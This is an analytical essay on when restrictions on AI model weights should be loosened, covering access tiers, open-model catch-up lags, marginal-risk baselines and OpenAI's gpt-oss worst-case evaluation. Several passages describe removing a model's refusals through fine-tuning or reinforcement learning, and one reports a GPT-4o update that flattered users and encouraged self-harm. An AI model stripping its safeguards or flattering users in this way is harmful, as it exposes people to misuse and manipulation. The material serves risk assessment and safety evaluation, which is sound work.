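# When Open AI Models Catch Up: Delayed Release, Review and Expiry of Restrictions on Model Weights

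## Why a restriction on model weights can lose its purpose

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training is expensive, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A developer with a new model must therefore decide separately who may have its weights.

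Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. These open-weight models are often called "open source", but most come without the training data and code that the term normally implies. Other developers keep the weights to themselves or share them only with approved users. A common reason for restricting the most capable models is fear that people will misuse them, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only approved users access to Claude Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, other companies continue to publish weights. Once anyone can download a model of similar ability, a restriction may no longer keep that ability from anybody, and the developer has to consider whether to loosen it and by what rule.

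### From hosted service to public download

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from systems that outsiders cannot access to systems whose components are all public. For a restriction on weights, it is most useful to sort these levels by what the developer can still do at each.

| What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
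| A hosted service: users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) | Monitor use, limit or block accounts, update filters, replace the model, switch it off |
| Fine-tuning through an API: users train the model further on their own data, without receiving the weights | All of the above, with more to watch for |
| White-box access: vetted researchers examine the model's internal workings on the developer's servers or premises | Supervise the work and end it |
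| Weights for approved researchers: selected people download a copy | Choose recipients, set terms, refuse further copies |
| Public download | Stop its own distribution, publish a safer successor, ask hosting sites for help |

Fine-tuning access lets users make a model do more, including harmful things, but the developer keeps the weights and can monitor usage and revoke access. For this reason, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 policy statement from the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, treats fine-tuning access as a stage between ordinary API access and publishing the weights. White-box access goes further by showing researchers the model's internal signals, and an attacker with enough of these can begin to reconstruct the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that developers can reduce this risk by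 keeping the weights on their own servers or having researchers work on site.

Releasing weights only to approved researchers is a difficult case, because a researcher with a copy on a university machine can do everything a member of the public could do with it. The developer then has to rely on the researcher's promise and the university's security. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends such a tier for models that are too dangerous for general release but scientifically valuable, modeled on the biomedical archives that release sensitive data only to credentialed scientists. Meta tried a user restriction with its LLaMA 1 model in early 2023, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Vetting also varies. On Hugging Face, the main public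 repository for models, a "gated" model often requires only that the user share a username and an email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). That is hardly a restricted tier, if the term means a class of models open only to approved users or under conditions that somebody checks.

A developer loses most of its control over a model as soon as the public can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could only have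 published a corrected version and hoped that people switched.

Safeguards on open weights are no more reliable than recall. A content filter released with the weights is a separate program that the user can leave off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but further training can reverse this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, reports that doing so takes dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes. The same guidance notes that after publication, the developer can still slow the model's spread by halting downloads, and can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by releasing a better replacement. Bengio and colleagues add that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a real obstacle for casual misusers. It does little against a determined person who already has a copy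 or knows someone who does.

### The argument from an open equivalent

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes model R, learns that it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and makes its weights available only to verified researchers. Seven months later, another company publishes open-weight model S, whose average score across many benchmarks equals R's. A researcher without access to R's weights writes to its developer and asks what purpose the restriction still serves.

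The researcher's reasoning, set out in full, goes like this:

1. The restriction exists to keep a certain capability from certain people.
2. An open-weight model now offers that capability.
3. Those people can get the open-weight model and use it.
4. Given that they can, another source of the capability adds little harm.
5. Openness has benefits.
6. So the developer should loosen the restriction.

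This is a respectable argument, and developers already act on versions of it. Thinking Machines defended releasing its Inkling models partly by arguing that people could already download models that were comparable or stronger in the dangerous domains. But each premise is a factual claim about particular people and a particular capability, and S's overall score is evidence for only one of the premises.

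"Preventing misuse" is too vague a purpose for judging whether a restriction still serves it, because potential misusers differ so much in their means. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources on the scale of an AI developer's. The last group may never have depended on R's developer. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to the capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through an intermediary. The restriction on R may have been weak against such groups from the first day, in which case S changes little for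 them, but it may have worked well against ordinary users until S appeared.

Another aim of some restrictions is to buy time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the interval before open-weight models catch up as a period in which defenders can prepare. If that was the reason for R's tier, that period ends when an open-weight model with R's dangerous skills appears, whether or not defenders have finished preparing.

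**The match in capability.** The researcher has S's overall score, which is weaker evidence than it seems because two models can have the same average and still differ in the capability that led the developer to restrict R. Commey defines a substitute by the task and the person, so one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity exercises but only like the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

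The assessment should also compare S and R with their safeguards removed. Users can train refusals out of S, so a test of S as published may understate what it offers. Tse and colleagues want assessors to measure the most that a well-resourced user could extract by further training. If R were published, users could remove its safeguards in the same way. Benchmark tables seldom include either model without its safeguards.

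**Getting and using the open model.** Anyone may download an open model, but not everyone has the means to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running either of two large open-weight models of the time on one's own hardware took at least eight top-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers and electricity. Few lone hackers can afford that, but they can pay someone else to run the model. At the prices that developers advertised in mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that one very long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosting again puts a company in a position to watch what a criminal does, however, so using S unobserved may require different resources from using it cheaply.

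A user's own skill matters less than one might expect, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from S and upload the result for people who couldn't have done the work themselves. An estimate of who can use S therefore has to account for the help people will get from others.

The premise about added harm rests on the idea that a second copy of something freely available changes little. The risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline is usually called marginal risk, and its size depends on the baseline chosen. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large increase. R might also be easier to use than S, even if the two are equally strong. Thinking Machines considered this possibility for Inkling.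 It called a finding that the model did not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to obtain.

The least disputed premise is that open weights have benefits. Users can run a model on their own computers and keep patient records or client files there. They can adapt it to languages that the developer neglected. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights, and outsiders who have them can check the developer's claims. Security teams can build defences on a model that no supplier will alter or withdraw.

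But the argument requires that opening R would bring benefits that S has not already brought. If S is so close to R that misusers gain nothing from having both, then a hospital or a small security firm with access to S may gain little from R either. The case for opening R is strongest when misusers and legitimate users are in different positions, for example when attackers have access to S but the defenders who need R have no good replacement for it. The case is also strong for research into R itself, since nobody can check claims about R by studying S.

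Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion leaves open how far to loosen the restriction. R's developer could admit more researchers to the tier, offer R to the public as a monitored service, or publish the weights. Evidence that amply supports the monitored service may fall well short of supporting publication, because the developer can withdraw a service but can't recall published weights.

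### What can be undone

Re-tiering means moving a model to a looser or stricter tier after its first classification. A developer can loosen or tighten access to a hosted model. It can also publish restricted weights at any time, but it can't recall them afterwards. If Tse and colleagues' framework puts an open-weight model in its "red zone" of unacceptable risk after release, the remedies it offers depend on people other than the developer, such as those who run the threatened systems.

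A developer may be unable to tell whether S is truly equivalent to R. If it waits and later learns that S was equivalent, it can publish R's weights, and people will have gone without them for some months. If it publishes and later learns that R has a dangerous ability that S lacks, it cannot undo the release, and the exposure continues until defences improve or the ability stops mattering. Commey's comparison of release policies therefore counts irreversibility as a separate disadvantage of release, in addition to the ordinary misuse it permits.

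Delaying release also carries risks, and the lost time cannot be recovered. A software flaw that a defender could have repaired in May may already have caused harm by November. Commey concedes that restricting access can also lead to lasting losses, if the provider is broken into or captured politically. Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

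Publication is as irreversible after seventy months as after seven, so a developer who treats irreversibility as decisive will never release any weights, however many equivalent models appear. Irreversibility is better treated as a reason to require stronger evidence for publishing than for waiting. How much stronger is a matter of judgement, and the available rules differ in who makes that judgement and when.

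For model R, seven months on, there are four broad responses:

- **Release on a schedule:** the developer publishes R's weights on a date it fixed in advance, say a year after launch, and the arrival of S does not move the date.
- **Review on a trigger:** the developer had named the appearance of a model like S as an event that obliges someone to re-examine R's tier, and that person may decide to leave R where it is.
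- **Expiry:** the restriction ends on a set date unless someone renews it, and whoever wants to renew it must now explain why S makes no difference.
- **No change:** R stays in its tier, with no duty on anyone to reconsider.

When the people in charge are busy or cannot agree, a schedule or an expiry date favours opening R, but a review that nobody carries out leaves R closed, as if there were no rule.

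## How to tell whether an open model has caught up

Before a developer loosens a restriction because an open-weight model has caught up, someone has to decide that it has. The usual evidence is an estimate of how many months behind open models are. In 2025 and 2026, analysts' estimates ranged from two months to ten, and the analysts disagreed more about what to measure than about the models.

### The catch-up lag

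The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. If an open-weight model released on date D scores *s* on a test, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored *s* or more, the lag is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), defines the lag this way and applies the definition only to open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model. In June 2026, that left 23 of 324 models.

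For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 (D). The first publicly available closed model to score as high, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September (T), so the lag is 64 days.

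The lag depends on the choice of both dates. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, and using that date would shorten the lag to 52 days. For a restriction on weights, the right date is the later one, when Moonshot released the weights, because it could have withheld them until then.

The choice of T can matter more. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 114 days later. Counting from the end of training would then add nearly four months to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched Fable. To measure how long a restriction kept something out of reach, it makes most sense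 to count from the day the restricted model reached its first approved users.

The 64-day lag is the time open models took to reach 337 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in Raschka's comparison. It is separate from the gap to the best closed model, which was 31 points on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. We don't know how long open models will take to close that gap.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the time lag between open and closed models to calculate the gap in capability. Its data come from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the lag on this measure at about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the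 best open one can. This gap can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the task length for closed models began to double twice as fast, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that the best closed model could handle tasks about three times as long.

Past lags can also be unreliable forecasts, because a lag can be calculated only for a level that open models have already reached. An average of these lags leaves out restricted models that no open model has matched, so it will be too short if the hardest levels take longest to match. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar warning about its own estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it said its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

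### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has twice used it to estimate an average lag. Barry used Epoch's separate cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. AISI runs its own cybersecurity tests and updated its findings in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The table lists these results alongside Raschka's figure and a comparison of 17 separate benchmarks from around mid-2026.

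| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, mid-2026 | Nine with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, mid-2026 | Eight with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
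| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its weight release | 64 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated cyberattacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro against a closed model from June | About 5 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people use different standards for when two models are equal. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could count as level even if it scored lower in most of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate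 to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The scores are uncertain, so whether an open model counts as caught up can depend heavily on the standard of proof. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152 on the index, with an interval from 148 to 159. The central estimates for GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, both fall inside that interval. Epoch AI's test is stricter than comparing intervals by eye because it compares the two models within each resample.

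The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. An open-weight model's lag is smallest when its weights come out, then grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days, but by 3 December the lag had grown to 93. Epoch AI's daily average includes this time after release, so it will tend to be higher than a figure taken on release day. Barry's estimate may also include some of it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the estimate as a comparison with the best closed models of six to seven months ago, which suggests counting back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already out in August.

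The measured lag is longest on private benchmarks. The comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a set score, usually a multiple of 5%, to when an open model did. On public benchmarks, a developer can train its model on similar questions, or on the questions themselves if it filters its data badly. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks will understate the lag. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to think its own figure is too low.

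But the private results may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. A few "private" benchmarks have also been partly exposed to closed developers. I think eight to ten months is a plausible upper estimate of the lag in general ability, and three or four months is probably too short.

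The choice of benchmarks can double the measured lag even when the starting point is the same. OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, on 12 September 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, 130 days behind the closed frontier, which is exactly the time between o1-preview's launch and R1's release. Cloutier and colleagues also measure from o1-preview's launch but use a different set of benchmarks. On their composite score, open models took about eight and a half months to catch up, with an updated version of R1 in May 2025.

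This also makes it hard to establish a trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new era. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has been wider since. A developer who sets the length of a restriction by assuming that lags will keep halving, or keep growing, is relying on a disputed reading of the data.

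Lags differ by domain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level, but on long simulated attacks it was nearly seven months behind. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

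### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July. By general measures it was close to the frontier. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to the analyst scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Raschka puts its lag at 95 days.

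AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July. They switched off the safeguards around the American closed models in the comparison so that refusals would not hide what those models could do (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

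One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

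The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% on average |
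| ExploitBench, flaws taken to code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

The last row is weak evidence on its own, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The code-execution result is much stronger evidence, and the average number of steps agrees with it. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the assessment preliminary.

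Still, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when GLM-5.2 was released. A success rate of one in ten can also be useful to some attackers, because ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts help an attacker only if the failures go unnoticed. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test can't measure how many attempts an attacker could make against a real target.

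Suppose a developer had a restricted model as good at hacking as the best American ones, and published its weights that July because Kimi K3 had nearly caught up overall. Attackers could then have achieved code execution with about half of these browser flaws, whereas Kimi K3 could do so with none. The difference did not last long. By December, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so that test could not show which was stronger.

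### Four meanings of "comparable"

People who call an open-weight model "comparable" to a closed one may mean that the two have the same overall score. This is the easiest comparison to make, since testing firms often publish such scores within days of a release. Matching scores are a sensible reason to examine the models more closely, but the Kimi K3 results show why they can't replace that examination.

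A claim that an open model has caught up may instead mean that it scores equally well in the dangerous domain that led to the restriction. This is much better evidence, provided that the tests cover the domain properly, which for hacking means long attacks as well as short tasks. A match in one domain does not establish a match in another. AISI warns against drawing any conclusion about other capabilities from its cyber tests, so those tests are no help with a restriction imposed because of biological weapons.

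A stricter meaning of catching up is equal ability after fine-tuning. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to train some of that skill back in. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model before release to look for such hidden potential. AISI did no such fine-tuning and says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly. Sometimes an attacker needs no further training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits and came without meaningful safeguards.

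The last meaning of "caught up" is equal usefulness given hardware and cost. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Smaller models catch up later, so people who must run a model at home face a longer lag. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

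An open model may be cheaper for those who can pay a company to host it. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Benchmarks also miss some of what makes a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their composite score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

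Before publishing restricted weights, a developer should check that the open model is equally capable in the dangerous domain after fine-tuning both models. The aim is to find out whether publishing the weights would let people do more harm than they already can with the open model. Hardware and cost also matter because they determine who can use each model. If the open model runs only in a data centre and the restricted one would run on a laptop, the restriction may still hold back people with little money, even if the two models are equally capable. If the developer instead plans to offer the restricted model as a hosted service, its filters and monitoring stay in place, so the developer should compare the open model at its strongest with the restricted model as users would encounter it, with those safeguards on.

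The assessor also has to show that the models are equal, which is harder than failing to find a difference. With ten attempts each, the difference between one success and six is not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.057). An assessor who treated "no significant difference" as equality could therefore have concluded that Kimi K3 matched one of the best closed models on "The Last Ones". Using fewer attempts would make that conclusion easier to reach.

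A safer method is to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then run enough attempts to rule out a larger one. If both models complete an attack about 60% of the time, it takes roughly 400 attempts per model to show that their success rates are within ten percentage points of each other. With that many attempts, there is a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rates are this close, and an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion if they are equal. At AISI's prices of about $85 per attempt for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, the test would cost about $52,000, which is small compared with the cost of training.

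## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Differences in test scores matter to a release decision because of the harm that people could do with the model. To judge whether publishing weights would increase that harm, developers usually estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm under the baseline

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The first term on its own is the absolute risk.

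Developers favour the marginal figure partly because it is easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. An assessor who does not know how many groups want to build a biological weapon can still compare how much two models would help such a group. But to turn that comparison into a risk, the assessor needs to measure harm as an absolute amount, because a percentage can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

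One way to estimate marginal risk is to work through an attack scenario twice, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Assessors first estimate every quantity in the scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice. They then repeat the estimates with language models included and take the difference. This works for cyberattacks, which happened long before AI, but less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no history without AI to compare them with.

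### A framework for open-weight models

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought marginal risk into the debate over open-weight models. Researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Some had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, while others replied that this information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the two sides were answering different parts of a larger question, and they adapted a method from computer security to set out all the parts. The table gives their six steps and two worked examples.

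| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
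| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Several real incidents; users can train a model to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread |
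| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to good tools, and use them | Models already released stay in use, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. None of those six was enough on its own to establish that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong.

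The low rating for software flaws is now outdated. It relied on the lack of any known malicious use and on the assumption that AI would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can see which part of the assessment to redo.

The second step uses a world without open models as the baseline, but the framework allows others. Kapoor and colleagues mention comparing an open release with a hosted service, and warn against assuming that the hosted service is safe, since users sometimes get round its safeguards. This is the natural comparison for a developer thinking of loosening a restriction. The baseline is then the model in its present tier, including any misuse that already gets past the vetting.

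The framework was not meant to settle a release decision by itself. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and can't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### Baselines with and without AI

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two baselines that developers often conflate. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently say which baseline they meant.

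The choice of baseline can reverse a decision about whether to publish a model. Suppose criminals of moderate skill attempt 1,000 attacks on hospital networks each year. Without modern AI, 20 succeed. With the best open-weight model already available, 90 succeed, and with a new, slightly better one, 100 would. The developer of the new model will publish it only if the marginal risk is below 30 successful attacks a year. The marginal risk is 10 attacks relative to the existing open-weight model, so the developer would publish, but 80 relative to no modern AI, so the developer would not.

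| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Successes after release | Marginal risk | Below 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-AI | 90 | 100 | 10 | Yes: publish |
| Pre-AI | 20 | 100 | 80 | No: withhold |

Both calculations are correct. Withholding the model would prevent 10 attacks, the post-AI figure. The other 70 come from models that people can already download, so the developer cannot prevent them. The post-AI baseline therefore better measures the effect of this one decision. A developer who withholds the model because of the pre-AI figure needs a further reason, such as a realistic hope that other developers will withhold their models too.

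The pre-AI figure is more useful to the hospitals because it shows that successful attacks will be five times as common as they were before AI, and that they need defences to match. It also shows a trend that the post-AI figure does not. If seven more developers each published a model that added 10 attacks, every release would pass and the yearly total would reach 170. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

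A fixed baseline also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025 the Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline in its initial assessment of a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. A fixed baseline gets harder to apply every year, because assessors have to imagine how attackers and defenders would have developed without AI.

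The "post-AI" baseline is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether it should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If the developer in the example had also published the model responsible for the 90 attacks, it would be using its own last release to excuse the next one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this for open-weight models as a "slippery slope". Closed models belong in the baseline only to the extent that misusers can get past their safeguards, which is hard to measure.

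*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) lists several baselines that developers still use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Two companies that both report "no significant marginal risk" may therefore have found quite different things.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline. OpenAI made such a comparison before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible.

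They imagined a misuser with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this person, they used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It then refused almost none of them, and its general ability did not suffer. Next, they trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or system to find hidden text.

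The biology comparison included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also included a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, as a rough upper limit on what someone could get by getting past the public version's refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

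| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Fixing problems in unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly above all three |
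| Four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The nonprofit SecureBio helped run the four outside tests. The fine-tuned model was the strongest open-weight model in biology overall, by a small margin. The version OpenAI released had a smaller lead. When it ran without a browser, an existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

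In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy, and no model completed any of them without hints.

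OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The biology and hacking results support that decision in different ways. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with what people could already download, which is a post-AI baseline. In hacking, they compared it only with o3, so they had no direct measurement of whether it was better at hacking than other open-weight models. They relied instead on its being too weak to cause much harm, an argument about absolute risk that would hold even if gpt-oss had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

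The biology comparison is also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. With the same training, the other open-weight models would probably have scored higher, which would have reduced gpt-oss's lead. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also did not train the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. OpenAI's policy tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the team did not test for it because they considered the model far from the policy's High level in that area.

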